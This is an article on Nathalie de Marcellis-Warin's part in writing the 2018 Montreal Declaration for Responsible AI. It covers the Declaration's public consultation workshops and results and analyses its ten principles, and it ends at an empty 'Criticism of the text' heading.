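# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

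## The Declaration and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's part in writing it

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, sell, regulate or use AI. The Université de Montréal opened the project to the public on 3 November 2017, when it presented a preliminary version at the close of the Forum on Responsible AI, a conference in Montreal. The final text came out on 4 December 2018. The Declaration credits its writing to a scientific team of 18 people, including Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, a professor of risk management who then headed the Montreal research centre CIRANO.

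### Origin, aims and status

The organisers used a method they called co-construction, in which experts write a draft, and citizens, specialists and interested organisations then revise it and propose ways of applying it. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, the draft was based on seven values, and more than 500 people took part in 15 workshops over three months. The university worked with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body. *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Montreal AI institute Mila, describes the Declaration as the product of more than a year of research and consultation.

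Two members of the team have publicly explained why they thought the Declaration was necessary. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Yoshua Bengio (2018) wrote that he had become a computer scientist to understand intelligence, and that this science was now leaving the university laboratory for uses that could be beneficial or harmful. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Université de Montréal philosopher who started the project, gave a more political reason. He told a House of Commons committee that automated administrative decisions affect citizens' lives, default options shape their choices, and personalised recommendations change how they live and think (openparliament.ca).

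The introduction to Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets three aims: to establish an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits from it, and to open a national and international forum on how to make AI development equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable. The preamble adds a reason for consulting the public. It describes the first danger of AI as the illusion that calculation can master the future, and it leaves citizens to choose the moral and political ends that would make the risks worth taking.

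The Declaration is voluntary. Anyone who wants to take part in responsible AI development can adopt it, including people who want to contest a bad project or alert the public to one. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI keeps separate lists of the citizens and the organisations that have signed. Its list *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* gives a total of 306 organisations, including the City of Montréal, McGill University, Mila and the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator. The text also urges politicians to set up a framework for the digital transition quickly, and its drafters thought that legislators and lawyers could translate the principles into their own terms. They called the Declaration an "open guidance document", which others should revise as the technology and people's experience of it change.

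### A career in risk

De Marcellis-Warin studied applied mathematics at Aix-Marseille University and earned a doctorate in management science, specializing in risk and insurance, at the École normale supérieure de Cachan. She taught at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and HEC Paris before moving to Montreal, according to *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, a biography on the website of her new employer, IVADO. She joined CIRANO as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000 and became its vice-president in 2008, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin*. She is also a full professor of mathematics and industrial engineering at Polytechnique Montréal.

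Much of her work is unrelated to AI, including studies of the transport of hazardous materials, the cost of damage to underground pipes and cables, and the safety of hospital care. In 2008 she founded RISQH, a network where healthcare institutions share what they know about managing risk. Her work on the Declaration grew out of her research on how the public perceives risk and what it will accept. Since 2011 she has led the CIRANO Barometer, a recurring survey of Quebecers' concerns.

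She became president of CIRANO on 29 August 2016 (CIRANO, *Renouvellement du mandat de Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, présidente-directrice générale*, 2020) and stayed for ten years. On 27 August 2026, CIRANO marked her departure with an evening of tributes (CIRANO, 2026). On 1 September she became chief executive of IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium, an appointment CIRANO had welcomed in June (CIRANO, 2026). Her role there includes a research initiative on what IVADO calls robust, reasoning and responsible AI. The city also made her a knight of the Ordre de Montréal in 2026. The citation, *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin* (Ville de Montréal, 2026), praises her work on social acceptability and the societal impacts of AI but does not mention the Declaration.

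### The credits and the committees

The strongest evidence that de Marcellis-Warin helped write the Declaration is the credits page at the back. It attributes the writing to a "multidisciplinary and inter-university scientific team" that drew on the consultation and on dialogue with experts, and it lists her among the team's 18 members. The list is alphabetical and gives each member's post but not their task. Nathalie Voarino, the doctoral student who coordinated the project, gets the same kind of entry as Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. The page therefore doesn't show who drafted whole principles and who commented on a late version.

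Three days after the launch, CIRANO's *Official Launching of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development* (2018) described a second, more specific role for her, as a member of the Declaration's steering committee. She served under two senior administrators of the Université de Montréal, Louise Béliveau and Marie-Josée Hébert. The other members were Bengio, Rebecca Finlay of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Lyse Langlois of Université Laval and the philosopher Christine Tappolet. CIRANO was a partner in the project and she was running CIRANO, so its account is not independent. But CIRANO posted it the same week and named six other people who could have objected. The launch press release, which survives in a repost titled *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018), also introduces Bengio as a member of the steering committee, which confirms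 that the committee existed. There is no good reason to doubt that she sat on it.

The Université de Montréal's own web page is harder to reconcile with this account. Under the heading "Declaration Development Committee" it lists a leader, a management team and a scientific team of 14, and, under separate headings, the consulted experts and the working groups. Four of the 18 people in the published credits are not in the scientific team. Voarino is listed in the management team, the library scientist Marie Martel in the working groups, and the computer scientist François Laviolette among the consulted experts, but de Marcellis-Warin is not listed anywhere on the page.

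The page has no list for the steering committee, which may be the whole explanation. Here are the seven people whom CIRANO placed on that committee, checked against the other two lists:

| Steering committee, according to CIRANO | In the Declaration's writing credits | On the university's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Louise Béliveau | No | Consulted expert |
| Marie-Josée Hébert | No | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Scientific team |
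| Rebecca Finlay | No | No |
| Lyse Langlois | Yes | Scientific team |
| Christine Tappolet | Yes | Scientific team |
| Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin | Yes | No |

The web page also omits Finlay and Hébert, who was one of the two people in charge of the committee, so absence from it is weak evidence about anyone's involvement. The writing credits are more informative. Béliveau, Hébert and Finlay sat on the committee but received no credit for the text, so members were not credited automatically. De Marcellis-Warin may have earned her credit by drafting or by commenting on drafts, or the organisers may simply have credited the professors on the committee and left out the other members.

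An older IVADO biography, which has the same heading as the current one, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, gives her yet another title, member of the Declaration's "Development Committee". The same sentence appears in the programme for a summer school on bias in AI (IVADO, 2019), so the wording goes back at least to June 2019. If IVADO was following the university's usage, in which the Development Committee includes the scientific team, the phrase agrees with the printed credits. It could just as well be a loose name for the steering committee. The current biographies at CIRANO and IVADO say only that she "contributed" to the Declaration's development, which is vaguer but consistent with all the earlier descriptions.

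### Who did what

Other people directed the project. Dilhac initiated it and led its scientific committee, according to *Public Awareness Working Group*, a set of biographies from Canada's federal industry department (ISED). Christophe Abrassart, a professor in the Université de Montréal's School of Design, was scientific co-director and ran the citizen deliberation. Dilhac, Abrassart and Pascale Lehoux, who holds a chair on responsible innovation in health, led the analysis and the recommendations. Lise Gauvin, the dean of public health, led the evaluation of the process. Working groups that included many graduate students, from fields as far apart as robotics and criminology, did much of the everyday work. The findings, recommendations and method are in a separate *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*.

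Christophe Mondin, a research professional at CIRANO, belonged to both the group that worked on the deliberation and the one that worked on the analysis. CIRANO also counted Benoit Dostie and Thierry Warin, both of HEC Montréal, among its researchers who took part at various stages. Mondin has since worked with de Marcellis-Warin on several studies of digital technology, but the university lists him in his own right, and no source shows that she directed his work in the workshops.

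Two passages in the Declaration are close to de Marcellis-Warin's field. Under the eighth principle, prudence, everyone involved in AI development should anticipate harmful consequences, and a clause under the solidarity principle calls for AI that improves risk management and helps to spread risks more fairly. She may have helped write these passages, but nothing connects her to the wording of either, and the team included specialists in privacy, public ethics and responsible innovation who could also have written them.

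De Marcellis-Warin was not among the main presenters at the launch either. According to CIRANO, Bengio and Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, opened the event, and Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino presented the principles and recommendations. A panel of collaborators followed, but CIRANO did not record who was on it.

### Speaking for the Declaration

Her public role is easier to trace after the Declaration was published. She was scheduled to present it for forty minutes on 6 June 2019, at the summer school IVADO ran with Mila. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin invited by CUSI (Toulouse) for a workshop on AI* (2021) reports that she presented it again in April 2021, by invitation, at a workshop on AI and public policy. Her colleagues were evidently content to have her explain the text to outsiders, but these presentations don't show how much of it she drafted.

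Between those two dates she spoke on "Social Inclusion in the AI Pipeline" at the Responsible AI Summit, a conference that the events company RE•WORK held in Montreal on 24 and 25 October 2019. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin participated in the RE•WORK Responsible AI Summit* (2019) summarizes the talk in one paragraph, without quoting her. Most of the summary comes from the Declaration. It repeats the three aims almost word for word, and its conclusion, that the AI sector must be inclusive and reflect the diversity of society, repeats a clause of the seventh principle. The summary therefore indicates her topic but gives little evidence of her argument.

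CIRANO also advertised a video of the talk and a podcast that she made on the same occasion. The podcast is probably her episode of RE•WORK's interview series, *Women in AI*. RE•WORK describes the episode as a conversation about how she started in AI, why she is passionate about it and what she is working on, and does not mention the Declaration. No first-hand account by her or a colleague of what she did in the drafting has been found.

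### The founding of Obvia

Her role is clearer at Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies. Quirion announced its creation on 3 December 2018, the day before the Declaration came out. CIRANO (2018) reported that week that Langlois would lead Obvia and that some 20 universities and colleges and close to 90 research centres would belong to it. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, in partnership with the province's economy ministry, would provide $1.5 million a year for five years. Obvia's mandates included research, training, public consultation, and advice on policy and law.

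Université Laval's *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018) describes the observatory as the response to a call for proposals that Quirion and Quebec's three research funds had issued in May 2018, seven months before the Declaration was final. The initiative and the money came from the funders, so CIRANO was only partly right when it wrote, in its notice about the 2019 talk, that the observatory came out of the process of constructing the Declaration. The Declaration project did supply some of the people. Langlois had been on both its steering committee and its scientific team, and Dilhac later became co-head of the observatory's work on deliberation. The project also supplied a starting point, since Quirion said at the Declaration's launch that the observatory would "most certainly be based on the principles" in the text.

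As with the Declaration, sources vary in how large a part they give de Marcellis-Warin in founding the observatory. CIRANO wrote in December 2018 that she had been "very involved throughout the process". IVADO called her a co-founder in its 2019 programme, and its current biography of her says that she contributed to the observatory's creation. She is scientific director of the observatory's division for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys. CIRANO lists work on that function among her projects, with Dostie, Mondin and Ève-Lyne Comtois-Dinel. It also lists an Obvia barometer, with Langlois, Mondin, Warin and Peter Szewczyk, on the public's worries about AI and digital technology and the benefits people see in them.

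## How the public consultation worked and what participants said

The consultation started from a preliminary version published in November 2017, which consisted of a preamble and seven sentences, one for each of seven values. The principle of well-being covered all sentient beings. The principle of autonomy called for strengthening human autonomy and keeping the autonomy of computers under responsible control, and the principle of justice called for working to eliminate discrimination. The privacy principle would give people access to their personal data and to the kinds of information an algorithm uses. The knowledge principle promoted critical thinking and protection from propaganda, and the democracy principle promoted informed participation in public life. The responsibility principle gave everyone developing AI a duty to work against its risks. In an interim report the following June,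 the organisers explained that they had deliberately kept the wording simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete it (Déclaration de Montréal, 2018).

A committee of nine, including Bengio, Dilhac, Lehoux, Railton and Tappolet, wrote this draft. De Marcellis-Warin was not on it, but she sat on the ten-member scientific committee of the Forum where the university presented the draft. Her credit as a writer of the final text is therefore most likely for work she did after November 2017, when the consultation was under way or over. The organisers do not list her as a writer of the interim report either, although they list her CIRANO colleague Christophe Mondin.

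### Why the organisers chose workshops

The organisers wanted people to think together and come back with informed proposals, and they insisted that this "co-construction" was different from an opinion poll, though they thought polls useful to policymakers and social scientists. Two old objections to consulting the public are that people know too little about technical subjects and that demagogues can play on their prejudices. The organisers responded by mixing people of different backgrounds, informing them before they started, moderating the discussion and holding many small meetings.

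The organisers took part of their reasoning from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group judges independently and has a better than even chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member, and its reliability grows with the size of the group. For example, if three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). People who discuss a question no longer judge it independently, but the organisers accepted this because they thought well-run discussion makes each person more competent. They could not enlarge the groups, so they used more of them.

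This argument works for questions that have a right answer. It is less useful for deciding whether a medical app may use data without consent if that cures more people, which the organisers themselves treated as a choice between values. Their simpler argument, that AI affects everyone's life and so everyone should have a say in how it develops, suits such choices better.

### Inside a workshop

The workshops began in February 2018. Most were citizen cafés, three-hour meetings in public libraries. The organisers also held two full-day sessions, one at the Société des arts technologiques in Montreal on 13 March and one at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City on 6 April. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) gives two different periods for the 15 or so workshops, three months in one passage and February to October in another, so the organisers' totals are best read as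 approximate.

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran shorter and looser cafés outside the libraries. At the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April, high-school students and retirees discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator and ended up talking about cooking as an act of affection. No other group given that scenario had raised this.

A standard café followed a fixed timetable, starting with coffee and a half-hour introduction to AI, its ethical issues and the draft. The organisers' examples included Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses from the symptoms people describe. If Melody is wrong and the patient gets worse, is the developer to blame, or the company that profits, or the body that certified the product? Participants also received a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of measures they might recommend. They then split into three or four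 tables of six to ten people, each with a facilitator and a sector to discuss. They stayed at the same table, rather than moving between tables as in an ordinary "world café", so that they could discuss their sector in more depth.

Each table read one of 18 short stories that the organisers had written, all set in Quebec in 2025. In one, Olivier learns that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with similar biology and health records, has depression, and an algorithm advises him to seek preventive treatment. In another, a judge departs from the recommendation of software that puts a woman's chance of reoffending at 80%. Participants first identified the ethical issues that such a future might raise. They then worked backwards to measures that Quebec could adopt between 2018 and 2020, and wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing one of these measures. They spent the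 last half-hour comparing results with the other tables. The full-day sessions followed the same sequence, with the issues in the morning and the recommendations in the afternoon.

### The self-driving car and the street

The interim report describes one table's discussion at a library in detail. The table's eight members were interested in new technology and walked and cycled with their families. In their scenario, two Montreal boroughs have given priority to autonomous electric vehicles. The cars keep to 25 km/h, except on a few main roads, where they may travel at 50 km/h behind safety barriers during rush hour. Cyclists who resent losing the street throw themselves in front of the cars, knowing that an "altruistic" setting protects people outside the vehicle. Samia's partner, Robin, has switched her car to a "selfish" setting out of love, without her knowledge. When a protester named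 Laurène crosses the barrier, Samia's car does not react as Laurène expects, and Laurène is badly hurt. Technicians at the traffic control centre had also failed to slow the car.

The group began by writing questions on sticky notes and attaching them to the values in the draft. They asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars, whether roads in working-class districts would differ from those in wealthy ones, and whether someone could trace everybody's movements. They also asked whether hackers could take over a fleet. None of the seven values fitted that question, so they proposed security as an extra principle.

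After almost 45 minutes of discussion, participants voted with coloured stickers. They chose the risk of hacking a centralised traffic system, the risk of social exclusion if the cars' settings came to depend on class, and the loss of spontaneity and free movement under constant geolocation. They did not choose responsibility for the accident that ends the story.

The report includes three of the group's six proposals: training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence; a committee of different interests with real power to decide on incidents and injustices; and a review of the city's urban plan during the transition. For its front page, dated 13 March 2020, the group imagined public libraries offering a course in "autonomous mobility". The course would include test rides, an explanation of how the algorithms are set, and advice on joining the city's decision-making committee.

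Déclaration de Montréal praised this result as original, because debates about self-driving cars usually concern accidents and rarely justice or autonomy. The praise is only partly deserved, because the organisers had designed the scenario to move discussion away from the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a vehicle should sacrifice, and their plan listed justice in sharing public space as the scenario's issue. But the group did raise a new concern about justice, that richer passengers might get better settings.

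The other table described at length had almost ten researchers and experts, plus a woman who had already attended a library workshop. They discussed a logistics company that might cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs. On their front page, they announced a joint committee of several ministries, a $2 billion insurance fund financed by AI's productivity gains, and a $10 billion literacy fund. The two tables are hard to compare because they had different scenarios, but the experts clearly turned to government programmes more readily than the library group did.

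### What the tables chose

In all, 45 tables discussed five sectors. The team's analysis of their notes was preliminary and descriptive. The analysts took the two or three issues that each table had agreed were priorities and sorted them under the draft's seven values. They sorted the proposed measures into 11 categories. They counted tables rather than people, so a figure of 29 means that 29 groups reached agreement on something. The analysts worked mainly from the groups' posters and kept individual remarks separate, although they also considered some measures that people had mentioned only in discussion. They do not report having a second person code the same notes as a check.

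The table below gives the number of groups whose priorities touched each value, with the number of groups per sector in brackets.

| Value | Education (9) | Justice and policing (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | Published total (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
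| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

Responsibility came up most often, followed by autonomy and privacy. Participants chose issues, not values, so these figures don't show how they ranked the values. The totals add up to more than three values per table because the analysts could attach a single issue to several values. The row for justice contains a mistake. Its sector figures add up to 23, which would put justice level with well-being.

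The differences between sectors are more informative than the overall order. All five tables on work made justice a priority, mostly out of concern for who would share in the gains from AI and whether hiring software would discriminate. Ten of the 12 health tables chose responsibility and nine chose privacy. Health had the most tables, so it contributed heavily to responsibility ranking first overall. Only five of the 11 smart-city tables chose responsibility, while nine chose autonomy.

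Participants in every sector proposed three kinds of measure to address these issues: legal rules, training for everyone, and independent bodies or officials to oversee AI. Legal rules came up at 34 of the 45 tables, training at 29 and independent overseers at 26. In education, only one table in nine proposed an overseer. The organisers wrote that all the tables had agreed on the three measures, which their own counts don't support. They may have meant that all three came up in every sector.

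Some of the 190 proposals were very specific. One group working on justice wanted a human judge to hear every appeal against a computer's decision. Eight of the 12 health tables asked for some form of evaluation, such as ethical certification for medical algorithms and robots. A smart-city group proposed a board for connected objects, modelled on Quebec's rental board, that would set prices and certify that the data from a refrigerator belonged to its owner. Another suggested nationalising AI and making computer scientists civil servants.

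Most participants, whatever the sector, wanted AI to remain a tool and a human to make the final decision. One said, "AI proposes, humans dispose." They also saw benefits, such as shorter waits for the courts to process files.

### Questionnaire, briefs and the autumn sessions

People who did not attend a workshop could answer an online questionnaire with 35 questions, five on each value. Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, counted 83 respondents, 17 of them English-speaking, and noted that several knew a lot about AI. A very large majority opposed letting an autonomous weapon kill a human being. One dissenter asked why this should be forbidden if the weapon could decide better than a person. Respondents were split on leaving a vulnerable person in a robot's care, which some would accept only if there was no alternative. Many doubted that anyone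 could give informed consent to complex systems, since people already accept terms they haven't read.

The consultation also received about 15 written briefs from individuals and bodies such as Quebec's order of engineers and its access-to-information commission. Unlike at the workshop tables, privacy probably received the longest comments and responsibility received shorter ones. The commission's expertise in personal data may explain part of the difference. The briefs also contained more detailed proposals than a three-hour café could produce. Grant Wark, for example, described a "loyal" AI that would manage its owner's personal data and serve no company or state.

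The organisers held further sessions in autumn 2018, according to Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018). They met members of a coalition for cultural diversity to talk about AI and the arts, and had graduate students practise writing policy briefs on problems that citizens had raised. On 9 October, 26 people in Paris spent a day at three tables, one each on democracy, the environment and work. The seven members of the democracy table discussed a scenario about a faked video of a president during an election campaign. They proposed labelling news red, yellow or green for reliability. Although participants in the winter workshops had supported legal rules for AI, this table preferred professional standards to legal control because its members feared for freedom of expression.

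### Who took part and who set the terms

Men and women attended the winter workshops in almost equal numbers. According to Déclaration de Montréal, a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34 years old. The organisers sorted occupations into 15 sectors, from public administration to transport, and 34% of respondents named more than one. The profile is incomplete, because the figures for sex cover only 227 of the 500 or more people who reportedly took part.

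University faculties and research centres helped to recruit people who develop or use AI, while the libraries' local efforts did the most to bring in the general public. Anyone could come, but participants had chosen to spend an afternoon or a whole day talking about AI. Their concerns are evidence of what interested and mostly well-educated people think after a discussion, but the counts cannot show how common those concerns were among Quebecers in general.

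Experts also shaped what participants discussed by choosing the seven values, writing the stories and supplying the examples of possible measures, so some of the agreement between tables may come from these shared materials. Part of the ethicists' job was to tell participants which of their arguments were known to be mistaken or biased. Four of the nine people who wrote the draft, Dilhac, Gibert, Lehoux and Guillaume Chicoisne, are on the list of workshop participants. The organisers believed that experts who join in as citizens lose some of their authority over the others, but offered no evidence that this happened. De Marcellis-Warin is not on the list, but it names only people who gave permission.

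### Objections and replies

Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine made the sharpest criticism of this arrangement in their brief. They supported public consultation but feared that this one would serve to legitimise an existing document. They thought the draft had probably steered the debates, and that the public should have helped decide its contents from the start. Gibert, who had helped write the draft, reported the objection fairly but didn't answer it, treating it instead as a call for more democracy that in a way supported the draft's democratic principle. A better reply is that participants could and sometimes did go beyond the seven values, as the car table did with security, and that the final text has ten principles, though participants were still amending someone else's list.

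Other critics objected to the very idea of writing ethical principles for AI. Some asked whether doing so amounted to endorsing AI and the belief that technology can organise society rationally, and whether the effort would be better spent criticising AI. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such a profitable technology.

The organisers answered that these worries had a basis in history and should be taken seriously. But they asked the critics to join the deliberation and not to undermine efforts to steer AI. They argued that deploring the effects of technology would neither stop innovation nor change its direction. Dilhac and Abrassart kept this reply almost unchanged in the final report.

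The reply assumes that AI will go ahead in any case, which some of the critics disputed. In his brief, Jean-Claude Ravet, the editor of the journal *Relations*, challenged the idea that its spread was inevitable. It is also unclear why a voluntary declaration could redirect an industry if criticism cannot. The organisers' best answer is that they wanted the principles to lead to laws and public policy. In the workshops, people expressed outright doubt, and some proposed a moratorium. But in the closing exercise, every group was asked to propose an initiative for the responsible deployment of AI, which left little room for a group that wanted no deployment at all.

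In their own evaluation at the end of the interim report, the organisers judged that both the cafés and the full-day sessions had produced rich discussions and new proposals in a short time, and they credited the welcoming venues, the scenarios and the facilitators. They had worried that discussion might turn a group's suspicion of AI into outright hostility, but they cite no before-and-after survey that would show whether this happened. They were more candid about what the discussions had left unresolved. For example, participants wanted humans to keep control of decisions in hospitals, schools and courts, while the organisers expected that managers would want to automate some of those decisions to save money.

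## The ten principles and how the consultation changed them

The draft had seven values, each stated in one sentence. The final text has ten principles and 62 numbered clauses. Its tone is also firmer. The French draft used *devrait* (should) for what AI development ought to do, while all ten final principles use *doit* or *doivent* (must), although the Declaration is still voluntary.

Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018) explains the change in general terms. A value is something worth having, such as well-being, and a principle states what people should do about it, such as increase it. The organisers chose both based on what participants seemed to expect, but they also wanted to cover the priority issues, balance the values and keep the text coherent. They wrote that no algorithm existed for this task and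 that they had made the choices by deliberation. Comparing the two versions therefore shows what changed, but not who proposed a given change.

### Changes the organisers tie to the consultation

In June 2018, Déclaration de Montréal listed five concerns from the workshops that might deserve principles of their own: diversity, equity, prudence, transparency and the environment. The final report has almost the same list, but its heading refers to issues that "led" to new principles, where the June heading had "could lead". Four of the five became principles, which is the best evidence that the consultation changed the structure of the Declaration.

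Equity and diversity both came out of the draft value of justice, because some participants had talked about justice in terms of biased systems and others in terms of who would benefit from AI. The organisers first planned to put discrimination under diversity and the sharing of benefits under equity. In the final text, however, the ban on discrimination is under equity, while the diversity principle is mostly about standardised behaviour, restrictive user profiles and the make-up of AI teams. The final list of grounds of discrimination is open-ended, but it no longer names age or mental and physical abilities, which were in the draft.

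The prudence principle grew out of participants' mistrust. One feared that because algorithms seem scientific, people would forget they can be wrong, and others worried about hacking. The principle's requirement that AI systems meet security standards is the closest equivalent to the security principle the car table proposed. The sustainable development principle responds to another participant's complaint that everyone was forgetting the energy and space needed to store data. The drafters went further and called for "strong" sustainability, which means that man-made capital cannot make up for lost natural resources.

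The drafters made transparency part of the democratic participation principle rather than a separate principle, and the final report renames it "explicability or justifiability". At a Montreal library, one consultation table on work had asked for openness about variables, data and parameters, and for explanations in natural language. The final text calls for disclosure of the main factors and parameters behind a decision, and its glossary defines a decision as justified when people can communicate the reasons for it in natural language. This wording is close to the table's request, but the terms are common in AI ethics and the drafters could have chosen them anyway.

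### Changes with a less certain source

Solidarity is not on the organisers' list. Dilhac told the House of Commons committee that it does not appear in other documents of this kind, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But participants in every sector feared losing human relationships, especially between doctors and patients, and the organisers discussed part of this concern under well-being. This fear may be the source of the clauses on care. The clause on sharing risks is harder to trace. The closest parallel in the workshops is the insurance fund that the table of experts proposed for workers, but nothing connects the two.

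Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, although it had been a priority at more tables than democracy. Most of its content moved to other principles. Critical thinking, digital literacy and protection from propaganda are now under autonomy, and access to knowledge is under equity. The organisers also made digital literacy one of four priority areas for their policy recommendations.

The meaning of the responsibility principle changed between the draft and the final text. In the draft, it was a duty to work against the risks of AI, which is close to what the final text calls prudence. The final version concerns people handing their decisions over to machines. Participants had pressed this issue, particularly in the workshops on justice, where those at one table wanted human intervention in every final decision.

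In June the organisers wrote that most participants in these discussions wanted a human to make the final decision whatever the application. In the final report they added "when fundamental interests are at stake". This brings the summary closer to the final clause, which covers only decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The organisers may have gone back to their notes, or described the discussions in the light of the text they had written.

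### The ten principles

The table gives the probable origin of each principle and one of its most specific demands.

| Principle | Origin | A specific demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | Draft well-being | AI systems should not add to stress or a sense of digital harassment |
| 2. Autonomy | Draft autonomy and much of knowledge | Public institutions must not use AI to promote one idea of the good life |
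| 3. Privacy and intimacy | Draft privacy | Services must not make access depend on giving up control of personal data |
| 4. Solidarity | Unclear | AI should not replace people in duties that need good human relationships |
| 5. Democratic participation | Draft democracy and the call for transparency | Public bodies must open the code of their decision algorithms, unless it is dangerous |
| 6. Equity | Draft justice | Society should recognise users' digital activity as labour |
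| 7. Diversity | Draft justice | Each type of service must offer a choice of AI systems, to prevent monopolies |
| 8. Prudence | Concerns about trust and security; part of draft responsibility | AI systems must pass tests before going on the market, even if they are free |
| 9. Responsibility | Draft responsibility, with a new meaning | Only humans may decide to kill |
| 10. Sustainable development | Participants' concerns about the environment | Hardware makers must plan for repair and recycling |

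### Sharing risks and explaining decisions

Most of the solidarity principle is about relationships. AI should reduce isolation, help people work together and leave room for a patient's family and carers. The last clause is about risk, and it differs between the English and French versions. In English, AI should help create "a more equitable and mutual distribution" of risks. The French refers to a society that pools risks more efficiently, and doesn't mention equity.

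Insurance works by pooling risk. If 1,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, they can expect about ten losses a year, and $1,000 from each household covers them. The same clause calls for AI to improve risk management, which could undermine the pool. An insurer with a good enough model could identify a household with a 5% risk and charge it $5,000. The English wording gives that household grounds to object, but the French is less helpful because the insurer could call its new prices efficient.

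The democratic participation principle sets two standards for AI systems whose decisions affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The system must be intelligible to its creators, meaning that someone with the right knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Its decisions should also be justifiable to the people who use it or live with the results, in the form they would expect from a human making the same kind of decision. So if software is used to deny someone a job or social assistance, that person should learn which factors counted most, since the code alone would not be enough to justify the decision.

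The first standard is hard to meet with deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Engineers know the mathematics of a deep learning system but often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. The Declaration leaves open whether knowing the mathematics is enough. If it isn't, the clause rules out using many current systems for important decisions.

### Testing, blame and the human decision

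Under the prudence principle, AI systems must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity before they reach the market. Tests of these systems must not endanger people or damage their reputations, and public authorities must have access to the tests. In sectors where failures could do serious harm, companies and public institutions should share worldwide any flaws they discover. The text does not specify a threshold for passing or who should run the tests.

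Under the responsibility principle, only human beings can be responsible for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations. In the English version, a human "must" make the final decision, but only "where time and circumstance permit", while in the French version a human "should" make it, with no such exception. An emergency system that acts in milliseconds would fit the English text more easily. Both versions require, without exception, that a human make any decision to kill and not transfer responsibility for it to a machine.

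The principle's last clause, on blame, is its weakest. It states that when a reliable system causes harm in normal use, it is "not reasonable" to blame the people who developed or used it. But the glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Under a literal reading, a medical system that is wrong 49% of the time could count as reliable, and its makers could escape blame. The drafters surely did not intend this, and the strict tests under prudence should keep such a system off the market. The clause still leaves some victims with nobody to blame, since the machine cannot be responsible either, and the text does not specify who should compensate them.

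### How to read the principles together

The principles are listed in no order of importance. Readers may give one more weight than another depending on the circumstances, but they must interpret the principles coherently. In general, the limits of one principle are "defined by another principle's field of application". The principles reflect the culture of the society that produced them, and the drafters regarded them as a starting point for discussion with other cultures.

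Dilhac gave the committee the example of medicine, where privacy may count for less if using the data improves patients' health (the well-being principle) and each patient consents (the autonomy principle). On this reading, a medical app could not use patients' data without their consent, even if doing so would cure more people.

Several workshop tables wanted open-source AI in the justice system, or even throughout the public sector, but participants warned twice that transparency could help hackers. The final text reflects both views. It requires public authorities to open the code of their decision algorithms to everyone, but its prudence principle describes restricting access to an algorithm as wise when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

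Two examples, which are not the drafters' own, show how their rules apply. The first is software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Publishing its code would help defendants and researchers find errors. Some prisoners might learn to give the answers that lower their scores, but this is unlikely to be a serious public danger, so the authorities should publish the code. The second is a system that controls a city's driverless cars. If an attack is likely and could kill people, the city may keep the code from the public out of prudence. It would still have to show the code to the relevant public authorities and justify decisions to the people they affect.

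The rules work here because the clause on public code has an exception for algorithms that pose a high risk of serious danger if misused. The prudence clause is harder to satisfy, since misuse must also be *likely*. An attack with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 20 deaths, while one with a 90% chance of killing one person has an expected toll of 0.9. Read literally, the prudence clause could cover the second attack but not the first, while the exception for public code could cover both. The text also doesn't specify who should estimate these risks, and the agency running the system may prefer secrecy.

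Under another clause, which has no exceptions, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. If researchers develop an algorithm that criminals could easily misuse, the rule that principles limit each other doesn't settle whether prudence should limit openness or the reverse. The principles aren't ranked, so someone has to judge the particular case. This is reasonable for an ethical guide, but a law based on these clauses would have to specify who decides.

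### Criticism of the text

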